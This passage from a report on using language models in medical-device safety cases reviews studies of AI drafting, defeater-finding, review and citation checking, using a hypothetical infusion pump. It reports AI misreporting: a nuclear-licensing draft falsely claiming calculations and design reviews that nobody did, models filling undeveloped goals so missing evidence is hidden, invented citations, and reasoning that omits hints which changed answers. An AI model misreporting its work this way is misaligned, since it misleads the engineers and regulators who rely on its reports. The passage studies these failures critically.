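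Larger and newer models do much better. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from biomedical papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fabricated information. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods and identifying contradictions, the skills a safety engineer would most want when two test reports conflict.

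In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. Each model summarised two documents on rehabilitation after knee injuries in at most 300 words, and three experts working together did the same. Blinded reviewers gave the models and the experts similar ratings. The models also did about as well as the experts on questions with a false premise, such as whether an athlete can return to sport after 12 weeks just because they feel ready. These results are encouraging, but a study of two documents could easily miss a moderate difference.

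None of these studies used penetration test reports. Even a low error rate would add up over a whole file. If a model has a 5% chance of omitting an important condition from each finding, and its errors are independent, about 40% of its summaries of the pump's ten findings will contain at least one such omission (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

The manufacturer can prevent many of these errors by having the model fill in a form instead of writing freely. For each test, the form would have fields for the software version, the conditions, the number of attempts, the result and anything the tester left out. An engineer can check five short fields against a report much faster than they can check a paragraph. The entry for libraries loaded by cable would read "not tested", and anyone who wanted to close finding 6 would see it. Results should stay in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend.

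### A safety case for the blocked-line alarm

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way to draw a safety case as a diagram, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Rectangles contain goals, which are claims. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how several smaller goals together support a larger one. Circles contain solutions, which refer to evidence. Rounded rectangles give the context, and ellipses contain assumptions or justifications.

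Solid arrowheads link a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow ones link it to its context. A hollow diamond below a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has supported it yet.

A small part of the pump's case might argue that staff will learn about a blocked line in time:

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The pump warns staff of a blocked line soon enough to prevent serious harm | – |
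| C1 | Context | Software version 4.2; flow rates from 1 to 200 ml per hour | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about detection, the bedside alarm and the nurses' station | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Staff respond when they receive an alarm | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The pump detects a blockage within the time that clinicians have set for each flow rate | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report of blockage tests on version 4.2 | G2 |
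| G3 | Goal | The bedside alarm keeps working when the pump receives a malformed message | S1 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Report of malformed-message tests on version 4.2 | G3 |
| G4 | Goal, undeveloped | The alarm reaches the nurses' station during a network flood | S1 |

The claims are the goals, the argument is the strategy and the links, and the evidence is the two test reports. The argument can fail even if both reports are accurate. For example, G2 covers all flow rates from 1 to 200 ml per hour, so the argument fails if the tests supporting G2 cover only part of that range.

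The flow rate matters because the pump detects a blockage from rising pressure in the tubing, and the pressure rises slowly when the drug flows slowly. If the tubing can take in 0.5 ml before the pressure sets off the alarm, the alarm sounds after 18 seconds at 100 ml per hour but only after 30 minutes at 1 ml per hour. If the tester used only 100 ml per hour and a summary left that out, Sn1 would appear to support all of G2.

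G4 is undeveloped because the flood test used a single pump. The diamond shows reviewers that the manufacturer still has work to do, so leaving the gap visible is more honest than filling it with weak evidence.

### NASA's review of the early research

Researchers have proposed using LLMs to write assurance arguments, criticise them, and check the finished diagrams. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, safety researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether there was good evidence that any of these uses works. They found 14 works on the subject, including papers, preprints and two theses. Seven proposed that LLMs write arguments or parts of them, six that they find defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), and four that they turn parts of an argument into formal logic.

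Only eight of the 14 papers described a study of how well the idea worked. Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three types, and some papers contained more than one.

| Type of study | What the researchers did | NASA's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge check | Quizzed a model about the notation, for example on how many kinds of element it has | The answers are in manuals online |
| Replication check | Compared a model's output with an argument or list of defeaters that people had written | The model may have seen the original, and the original may be a poor standard |
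| Comparative performance | Compared several models or prompts, usually against a human example | The best model in the test may still not be good enough |

Graydon and Lehman see several problems with replication checks, although these look the most convincing. The published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model might reproduce an argument from memory. They were also small examples from academic papers and left out much of what real aviation standards require. One study faulted a model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, although nobody knows what the right number is.

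Graydon and Lehman also object to treating the text of a safety case as the case itself. For the pump, the hard work is deciding which flow rates to test, running the tests and judging whether 30 minutes without a drug could kill someone. A model could perfectly copy the diagram for a similar pump without anyone having done that work. They conclude that no study had shown an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

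AI-generated text can be fluent but about the wrong subject. For example, in response to a question about safety cases for "PES", Google's AI overview expanded the abbreviation as personal protective equipment and gave advice on masks and gloves. In this field, PES usually stands for programmable electronic systems.

### Filling in a template

Safety engineers often start from a pattern, a template based on earlier successful cases. It might contain the goal "{Hazard} is mitigated", with a note to repeat the goal for each hazard. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) converts such patterns into formal rules that describe every element and link. It then uses GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in the blanks and compares the results with cases written by people. This is a replication check of the kind NASA criticises,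 though more demanding than a quiz.

The results depended heavily on the system. For ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, the text match reached 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. For a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, the match was between 0.21 and 0.35. The published case for the pump dates from 2017, so the models could have seen it in training, but this evidently didn't help them much.

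Odu and colleagues suggest some reasons. The pump's pattern had 21 blanks, compared with 10 for the aircraft system. Patterns also use labels such as "one or more" without stating how many copies a system needs, so the models guessed the number. For an underwater vehicle, the human-written case had 24 elements, while GPT-4 Turbo's had 18 and GPT-4o's had 42.

Some of GPT-4o's extra elements came from filling in goals that the human authors had left undeveloped. In a real file, this could be worse than leaving something out, because it would hide that evidence is missing. A model given the summary of the pump's flood test might attach it to G4 and remove the diamond, even though the tester had connected only one pump.

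GPT-4o's text for the pain-relief pump was much closer in meaning to the human version when the model had facts about the system. The similarity score was 0.27 when it received only the formal rules, and 0.81 when it also received background on the notation, details of the pump and a worked example. But a score of 0.81 doesn't show that the argument is sound. "The alarm sounds within 30 seconds" and "the alarm sounds within 30 minutes" differ by one word, so the score may barely change when the model writes the wrong one.

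### Claims about work that nobody did

Work in the nuclear industry provides a closer test of drafting from many real documents. A US nuclear plant needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it makes certain changes, such as raising its power output. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory tried to draft applications for these amendments with AI. They concentrated on the Farley plant, which had filed a real application in 2019.

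In one experiment, the laboratory's own AI system, based on GPT-4o, wrote a section on the machinery that positions the control rods. The researchers gave it the corresponding sections from other plants as examples. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable, and the draft covered all the main points. But the draft stated that updated loads on the equipment were within the allowed limits, although nobody had calculated them. It also gave the temperature of the coolant entering the reactor as 554.2°F instead of the correct 541.1°F.

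The researchers then added pages from a search of Farley's own documents. The new draft still contained a wrong temperature, 553.8°F. It cited the 1974 edition of an engineering code instead of the 1968 edition the plant used, and it falsely claimed that someone had reviewed the existing design for the effects of the change. A small model that the laboratory had trained on the regulator's public documents essentially copied the section from another plant.

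Such claims probably arise because plants file an application after they have done the calculations, so every example the model received reported completed work. Likewise, if earlier safety cases for pumps state that "the team repeated the alarm tests after the software change", a model will probably write that sentence for the new pump whether or not anyone repeated the tests. The manufacturer should give the model a list of the work its engineers have completed, and an engineer should delete any statement about work that isn't on the list.

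Mapes and colleagues also drafted the main technical attachment, about 144 pages, and measured how similar it was to the real one. Examples from other plants, sorted by section, raised the average similarity for the GPT-4o system from 0.26 to 0.39. Retrieval made no significant difference to similarity. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is too coarse to catch a wrong number for a particular plant, so this result is weak evidence about whether retrieval makes the drafts more accurate. In the control-rod section, the expert saw no reduction in invented details.

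More capable models did better at finding single facts. The researchers asked five AI systems for the design pressure of the reactor containment at six plants or groups of units. One of OpenAI's research tools, which spent about eight minutes on each question, got all six right. When the researchers added "in psig", the unit of pressure, to one of the questions, the tool gave a wrong answer. The tests took place in February 2025, and current models would probably be more reliable. But a better model can't determine whether someone at the plant has done a calculation unless there is a record of it.

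### Looking for defeaters

A model may be more useful for attacking a safety case than for writing one. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of what can result. Searching for defeaters forces the people writing a safety case to consider why they might be wrong.

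GSN distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal, such as a test in which the pump missed a blockage, directly counters a claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim. For example, the blockage tests may have used shorter tubing than hospitals do. Longer tubing stretches more, so the pressure would rise more slowly and the alarm would come later.

Gohar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases and asked it for defeaters, with no further information about either system. One case covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beam, and the other covered a small drone's battery. Experts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

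It also suggested five plausible defeaters that weren't on the experts' list for the drone. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge obstacles such as birds, which apparently attack drones quite often. Other suggestions, such as budget constraints, were redundant or far-fetched. Gohar and colleagues didn't report how many poor suggestions an engineer would have to read to find the good ones.

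The model was weakest on defeaters that questioned an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the accelerator concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human experts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not. For the pump, a similar defeater would be that the clinicians' time limits in G2 are too long for a newborn. A model that treats the limits as correct will only produce reasons why the pump might exceed them.

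Graydon and Lehman use the accelerator test as an example of a replication check, so their objections about training data and small examples apply to it. They also object that many published defeaters, such as a power failure, are hazards that the safety analysis should already have found. Engineers gain little from a model's list that mostly repeats the hazard analysis. If the list contains serious hazards that the analysis lacks, the analysis itself needs more work, and adding a few notes to the safety case is not enough.

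Experts also disagree about which defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) examined the ratings that two safety experts gave to 171 generated defeaters for the accelerator and a car's cruise control. The experts rated how well each defeater identified the flaw, the part of the case it affected and the reason it mattered. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

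Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for the reasons in the cruise control case, where the experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Both experts used the top rating for most of the reasons, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The low kappa therefore makes the ratings look worse than they were, but 56% agreement still gives a manufacturer little help in deciding which defeaters to pursue.

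Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters, using ones on which the experts had agreed. It reached an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. The software could help engineers sort a long list, but it may do worse on defeaters on which the experts disagreed. It also can't determine whether the pump's testers used short tubing. Someone has to check the test report, and a defeater should stay open in the file until they have.

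### Reviewing a finished case

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers, giving them the text of four published cases, including the one for the pain-relief pump. The models had to apply the four steps of the GSN standard's review method: understand the argument, check its structure, check that it is clear and complete enough to follow, and look for defeaters. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, the models wrote 960 reviews.

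The pump's case mistakenly used the label G3 for two different goals, "Overinfusion is mitigated" and "Underinfusion is mitigated". The overinfusion goal was undeveloped, while the underinfusion goal had evidence below it. In one review, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked evidence, apparently mixing them up because of the shared label. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overinfusion goal had no support, and GPT-4.1 found all the duplicated labels in at least one review.

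Gemini's error would at worst have sent an engineer to look for evidence that was already there. The opposite error, crediting the underinfusion evidence to both goals, would be much more dangerous because it would make it seem that the manufacturer had dealt with overdoses when it hadn't. No model consistently found every undeveloped goal or every duplicated label.

Ordinary software can list repeated labels and unsupported goals correctly every time, so a manufacturer doesn't need a language model for these checks. The engineers should run that software first and correct the labels, so that a model reviewing the case won't confuse two goals. The model can then look for problems of meaning, such as a test report that covers fewer flow rates than the goal it supports.

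The evidence for that kind of review is mixed. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With the most detailed prompt, DeepSeek-R1's reviews averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 for how informative they were, but between 1.9 and 3.0 for how useful they were. The models often objected to outside documents that the case cited but that nobody had given them. They could also produce defeaters that would apply to almost any case, such as DeepSeek-R1's warning that a self-driving car system's test logs might not be enough if they weren't comprehensive.

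The models also rated the safety cases. Their average ratings were fairly similar, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as expected by chance. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't put a model's overall score for a safety case in its file. A specific objection, such as that a test at 1 ml per hour is missing, is more useful because an engineer can check it.

### Whether later studies answer NASA's objections

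The researchers who develop these tools mostly accept that people have to stay in charge. Odu and colleagues consider a partly automatic method more practical for now, and Yu and colleagues conclude that models can't replace human reviewers. Yu and colleagues also cite Diemert and others, who proposed a way to weigh the risks and benefits of each use and called for better evaluation standards. The remaining dispute is whether a model's help is worth the effort of checking it.

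Supporters of using AI to write safety cases point to the size of the task. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents, and preparing a large case can take months. Reviewers of such a long file may check its presentation and never get to the argument. Graydon and Lehman reply that most of the cost comes from gathering data and thinking, so a model that saves typing may not save much money. They add that supervising a model is a different job from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it.

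Later studies have answered only some of the objections. Yu and colleagues included a recent safety case for a self-driving car system to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training, and they judged the reviews directly instead of comparing them with a published answer. But their four cases had 24 to 76 elements each, far fewer than a full safety case. Rohlinger and colleagues again used the accelerator. None of these studies compared engineers who had a model's help with engineers who didn't.

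The safety case studies also all used models well behind today's. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with labels and structure. They might also find more defeaters, but nobody has shown this on a full case. Cost and the need for supervision don't depend only on the model.

A pump manufacturer could run a better test with an old safety case that it has never published. Engineers would plant a few faults in a copy. They might replace the blockage test report with the one for the previous software version, delete the flow rates from C1, and attach the single-pump flood test to G4. One group of reviewers would work without help, another would have a checklist of common defeaters, and a third would have the model. The company would count the planted faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent.

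The checklist group tests a suggestion by Graydon and Lehman that if models are useful mainly because they have learned common patterns of doubt, a printed list of those patterns might work as well and cost much less. If the group with the model finds more of the faults in the same time, the manufacturer has a good reason to use the model for reviews. That result wouldn't show that the model can write the argument, which would need a separate test.

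## Tracing every claim to its source

An engineer who doubts a sentence in the pump's safety case has to find the source passage and check whether it supports the sentence. FDA asks for links between the main documents, and a model can add citations in seconds, but a citation can be wrong and is only part of a claim's provenance.

### How a citation can fail

The cited document may not exist, because models sometimes invent references, and other models are poor at catching them. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with online search on 100 references, half of them invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. An automatic check in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels on 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't tell a source that doesn't exist from one it couldn't reach.

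A manufacturer can avoid most of this problem because the pump's file should cite only documents that the company holds. If each document has a number in a register, ordinary software can reject any citation whose number isn't in the register. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to legal questions, accepting an answer only if every citation matched a passage the search had returned. With a simple prompt, a model reached the right conclusion on 57% of 185 questions, but only 38% of its answers were both right and properly cited.

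A citation may also omit the version. "See the alarm test report" could refer to the report for version 4.1 or 4.2 of the pump's software.

Even the right version of a cited document may not support the sentence that cites it. This failure is the hardest to detect, because looking up the document number won't reveal it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking whether an authority supports a legal claim remained difficult even when the right authority was known.

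### Four grades of support

Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest that experts grade a source as giving direct support, partial support, no support or contradiction. Suppose the pump's test report states that, at 100 ml per hour, version 4.2 sounded the alarm 18 seconds after a blockage in all 20 trials. A model could cite that passage for any of these claims:

| Grade | Meaning | Claim that cites the passage |
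|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The passage establishes the whole claim | "In 20 trials at 100 ml per hour, version 4.2 sounded the alarm 18 seconds after a blockage." |
| Partial support | The passage establishes only part of the claim | "Version 4.2 sounded the alarm in trials at 1 and 100 ml per hour." |
| No support | The passage establishes none of the claim | "Nurses can hear the alarm from the corridor." |
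| Contradiction | The passage conflicts with the claim | "In every trial at 100 ml per hour, version 4.2 sounded the alarm within 10 seconds." |

The engineer should grade the claim only against the cited passage, even if they know more about the pump. Nurses may well be able to hear the alarm from the corridor, but the file needs a different source for that claim. If the passage contradicts the claim, the problem is more urgent, because one of them must be wrong.

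Claims that something is absent need particular care. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a model stated that a contract did not address intellectual property and cited a clause about sharing revenue. Similarly, a design document that never mentions passwords doesn't show that the pump stores none. To support that claim, the manufacturer would need a record that someone had searched the pump's memory.

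### How often sources support the claims

Models are now good at quoting accurately but less good at choosing enough text to support a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models passages from four medical guidelines and 222 invented clinical questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The table shows five of the results, as shares of all the claims each model made.

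| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

In most failures, the quotation only partly supported the claim, usually because the model added a detail that the quotation lacked. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation didn't include a starting time. Less often, models made a recommendation stronger or applied it to more patients. Contradictions were very rare.

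Many of these failures are easy to repair. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. An engineer could fix a similar claim about the pump by adding a second passage. Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to the best case, because the guidelines always contained the answer. They also note that a source can fully support a claim and still be out of date.

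Models do worse when they have to find their own sources on the web. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that links from leading developers' models worked at least 94% of the time and usually led to relevant pages. But the pages supported the cited facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The pump's engineers should therefore give the model a few well-chosen documents rather than let it search everything the company has.

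Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an older study in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. The older study's figures look worse partly because it counted whole responses, and a response failed if it contained even one unsupported claim.

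Citations can also get lost when several models pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that extracted snippets from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled cases. The step that summarised all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences, counting missing citations as well as invented content. The share of supported claims rose by about 5 percentage points when the model that wrote the final report was told to ignore uncited material and given original snippets instead of another model's notes. For the pump, the model should extract facts from one document at a time and pass on the original passage with each fact.

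### What automatic checkers catch

A second model can compare each claim with its source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report with planted errors. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest altered claims and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. However, they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

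The checker that Qian and colleagues built did better at a simpler task, flagging poorly supported legal claims without seeing the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Measured against the judgements of two people with legal training, it found 88% of the poorly supported claims, and 80% of its flags were correct. It agreed with them only weakly when choosing among four grades. A manufacturer can therefore use a checker to decide which claims an engineer should read first, but the engineer should assign the grade. None of these studies used a medical device file, so the error rates for the pump could be quite different.

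### An audit of 200 claims

Suppose a model generates 200 claims for the pump's file. Of these, 170 link to a source, and an engineer finds that the source directly supports the claim in 153 cases.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link coverage | 170 / 200 | 85% |
| Links that give direct support | 153 / 170 | 90% |
| Supported coverage | 153 / 200 | 76.5% |

In total, 47 claims need work, but a manager who sees only the link coverage might count just the 30 that have no link. The other 17 have links to sources that don't fully support them. Perhaps 12 are partly supported, four are unsupported and one contradicts its source. The engineer should start with the contradiction and any claim that affects a dose or an alarm.

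Link coverage is also easy to inflate. If the model adds a source to each of the 30 unlinked claims but only five of the new links give direct support, link coverage rises to 100% but supported coverage rises only to 79%. Supported coverage can also mislead, because deleting all 47 problem claims would raise it to 100% even if one of them described a real hazard that nobody had investigated. The manufacturer should therefore record why it deleted each claim.

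A checker would save some of this work. If it flagged 90% of the bad links and 30% of the good ones, it would flag about 15 of the 17 bad links and 46 of the 153 good ones. The engineer would read 61 links instead of 170, but would miss about two bad ones. Missing two might be acceptable for the battery display, but an engineer should read every link for the alarm.

### The source-linked safety item

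Gangopadhyay and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, propose keeping each generated statement together with its evidence and review history in what they call a source-linked safety item. The table adapts their example to finding 10, the delayed alarm for a blocked line, using invented document numbers.

| Field | What it records | Entry for finding 10 |
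|---|---|---|
| Identity | A stable reference | HS-10 |
| Type | Hazard, control, claim or another kind of item | Hazardous situation |
| Device link | The function, part or use concerned | Blockage detection and alarm |
| Source evidence | Documents, with versions and sections | Requirement R31, version 3; test report T12, version 2, section 4; failure analysis F6, version 1, row 14; complaint C88 |
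| Generated statement | The model's proposed text | A late alarm may leave the patient with too little of the drug while nobody responds |
| Rationale | Why the model proposed it | Version 4.2 waits for a higher pressure, which takes longer to build at low flow rates |
| Assumptions | Conditions an expert must confirm | Staff rely on the alarm as their main sign of a blockage |
| Uncertainty flags | Weak evidence, conflicts or duplicates | No test at low flow rates; may duplicate an existing entry |
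| Reviewer's decision | Accept, reject, edit, merge or split | Edit and merge with the existing entry |
| Reviewer's justification | A short reason for the decision | The existing entry covers blockages, but the software change adds a new cause and affects the alarm test |
| Change history | Later changes and new approvals | Linked to the change in R31; alarm test needs new approval |

The uncertainty flag matters most here, because without it a reviewer might assume the four sources also cover low flow rates. The manufacturer could improve the item by recording a support grade for each source, which the proposed fields don't include.

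Eleven fields for each of 200 claims would make 2,200 entries, so the manufacturer should probably complete all eleven only for findings, controls and the main claims in the safety case. Software can fill in the identity, document versions and change history, but a person has to provide the reviewer's decision and justification.

As part of a project called MedSafe, Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare the approach with plain prompting and with retrieval alone on at least two kinds of device. Until they publish results, the case for these items rests on reviewers' need for the information, and nobody has shown that collecting it this way saves time or catches more errors.

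### The record behind each item

The manufacturer also needs a record of how the item came about. This starts with a source register, which lists each document's number, version, date and cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the code, and it is practically impossible to make another file with the same code. An auditor can calculate the hash of the stored test report and compare it with the one in the register. If the two match, the file hasn't changed since the company registered it.

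| Record | What an auditor can reconstruct | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source register | Which exact file the claim cites | Whether the file is accurate |
| Prompt and settings | What the engineer asked for, including any wording that could have biased the answer | How the model used the instructions |
| Retrieved passages | What the model received, and what it didn't | Which passage influenced the sentence |
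| Model version | Whether the company had validated it, and which other items it helped to write | Why it produced this sentence |
| Original output | Which words came from the model | Whether they are true |
| Human edits | Who changed what, when and why | Whether that person opened the source |

The company has to save the output itself, because running the same prompt again may produce different text. For retrieved passages, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends recording the similarity scores and the access filter, which limits the documents a search can reach. If the filter had excluded the penetration test report, the auditor could see why the model never mentioned it.

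Someone who can edit both a document and the register could replace the file and its hash together. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log that makes this harder. Users can add entries but not change old ones, and the entries form a chain of hashes that breaks if an old entry is altered. According to *LAAF* (2026), such records have no standard format yet, and logging an output doesn't establish that it is correct.

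### Why the model's explanation isn't provenance

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The rationale in a safety item is part of the final answer, so it may well leave out an old risk score that influenced the model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o, whose reasoning often discussed the structure of a document without mentioning that the answer departed from it.

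A correct citation doesn't show where a sentence came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal workings of a small Llama model. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document. The researchers could make it add citations it had left out with almost no effect on its answers, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. Larger models may work differently.

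For most claims in the pump's file, it doesn't matter much where the model got them. If the model recalled a fact from its training and then cited a test report that directly supports it, the claim is still sound. The origin matters more when a claim is wrong and the engineers need to know what else the same cause affected. Comparing the model's output with and without the suspected document gives better evidence of the cause than asking the model why it made the claim.

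### What 21 CFR Part 11 requires

Part 11 applies when a manufacturer electronically keeps or submits a record that FDA's rules require. It therefore covers the approved risk file, but not necessarily every chat with a model. FDA gives the example of routine activity logs that a program saves automatically, which Part 11 doesn't cover if the manufacturer doesn't need them as evidence that the software is valid. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't normally cover the log of a brainstorming session with a model.

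eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* sets out the main controls. In a closed system, the people responsible for the records control who has access. The manufacturer must limit access to authorised people and be able to give FDA complete, readable copies of records. It must also have a secure audit trail that automatically records the date and time someone creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries, and the manufacturer must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record.

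These controls don't specifically require a record of prompts, retrieved passages or model versions. If an engineer pastes a model's paragraph into the risk file, the audit trail may show only that the engineer added it and when. A file can therefore comply with Part 11 without showing that a model wrote half of it.

FDA also exercises discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's validation requirements. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, adds that this discretion extends to some provisions on audit trails, retention and copying. The discretion does not remove the separate duty to validate quality system software, or any other duty to keep records.

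### Reopening findings after a change

Suppose that in version 4.3 the engineers raise the pressure that triggers the alarm, because nurses have complained about false alarms. The tubing can now take in 0.6 ml before the alarm sounds, instead of 0.5 ml. At 100 ml per hour the delay grows from 18 to about 22 seconds, but at 1 ml per hour it grows from 30 to 36 minutes.

Requirement R31 is now at version 4. Software can find and reopen every item that cites version 3. These would include finding 10, the safety case's claim about detecting blockages, and the sentence in the instructions that tells nurses how soon to expect the alarm. An engineer then confirms, revises or withdraws each one. The old test report still directly supports a claim about version 4.2, but it doesn't support the same claim about version 4.3. The support grade can therefore change without any edit to the text.

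This works only if the links are specific. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes "soft links", which point to a whole model of a system rather than the relevant part, so engineers must work out the effects of a change by hand. If the pump's items all cite "the software requirements", every small change to those requirements will reopen all the items, and engineers will soon approve them without reviewing them.

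Some affected items will have no link to the changed requirement, but a model can look for them. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that finds which requirements a change affects. On average, in tests on three car systems, it found 87.1% of the affected requirements, and 76.3% of those it listed were correct. At those rates, if a change affected 15 items in the pump's file, the tool would list 17, including 13 of the 15. Giving the tool a map of how the requirements depend on one another improved its results, so good links are worth keeping even with a capable model.

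A manufacturer with an old file may have to create the links first. *TraceLLM* (2026) found roughly 60% to 70% of the correct links between software documents, which would leave about a third for engineers to find.

Other events, such as a new complaint, a newly discovered vulnerability or a failed control, should also reopen items. If the company finds that a model version often drops test conditions, it can use the version records to identify every item that version helped write.

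### How much to log

Saving text takes few resources, but organising it, protecting it and retrieving it for an auditor takes more. FDA says that validation records need only enough evidence to show that the software works as intended for the risk involved. A manufacturer that keeps everything may also struggle to find a relevant prompt.

Confidentiality is a bigger concern. A full log of the pump's security analysis would contain working attacks on flaws the engineers haven't fixed yet. Complaint records may identify patients, and an outside supplier may keep its own copy of each prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions court orders to disclose records, so a company should expect that a log could become evidence in a lawsuit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists better privacy protection for sensitive logs as future research.

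The manufacturer can decide how much detail to log based on how it uses the AI's output. For text that enters the risk file or the safety case, it should keep the complete record. For brainstorming, a note of the date, the model and the ideas the engineers adopted is probably enough. The log can refer to a registered document by its number and hash instead of copying it, which leaves fewer copies of sensitive material to protect. But the manufacturer must then keep the original, because nobody can recover a document from its hash.

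The engineers should decide what to log before they start, because they can't recreate the passages a model received two years ago if nobody saved them. They can delete an unnecessary log later, unless a rule or legal claim requires them to keep it.

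## Reviewing, signing and submitting the file

The pump's records show who approved each item, but that person may have spent a morning with the test reports or skimmed for a few seconds. FDA told Purolea that an authorised person must review and clear its AI agents' output, and a quick skim could be mistaken for a review. Saying that a human reviewed the output is useful to a regulator only if the manufacturer can also explain which materials the reviewer compared and how many errors they found.

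### Checking a draft and doing the analysis

An engineer who analyses the pump's alarm has to work out what could delay it, while an engineer who checks a model's draft judges whether the delays listed there are realistic. Checking is faster, but nothing in the draft prompts the engineer to think of a delay that the list omits. Graydon and Lehman list 14 open questions about using language models in safety work, including whether people who supervise a model will still notice counterevidence and look for more evidence when they need it.

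Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Liu and Gao distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a false statement that the pump rejects altered libraries loaded by cable. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as the lost alarm in finding 3. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent text could strengthen the bias, but finds no study that tested this directly.

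Most of the experiments come from medicine, and none used a device file. They are still relevant because a doctor reading an AI diagnosis and an engineer reading an AI risk assessment must both decide when to reject plausible text.

### When the advice is wrong

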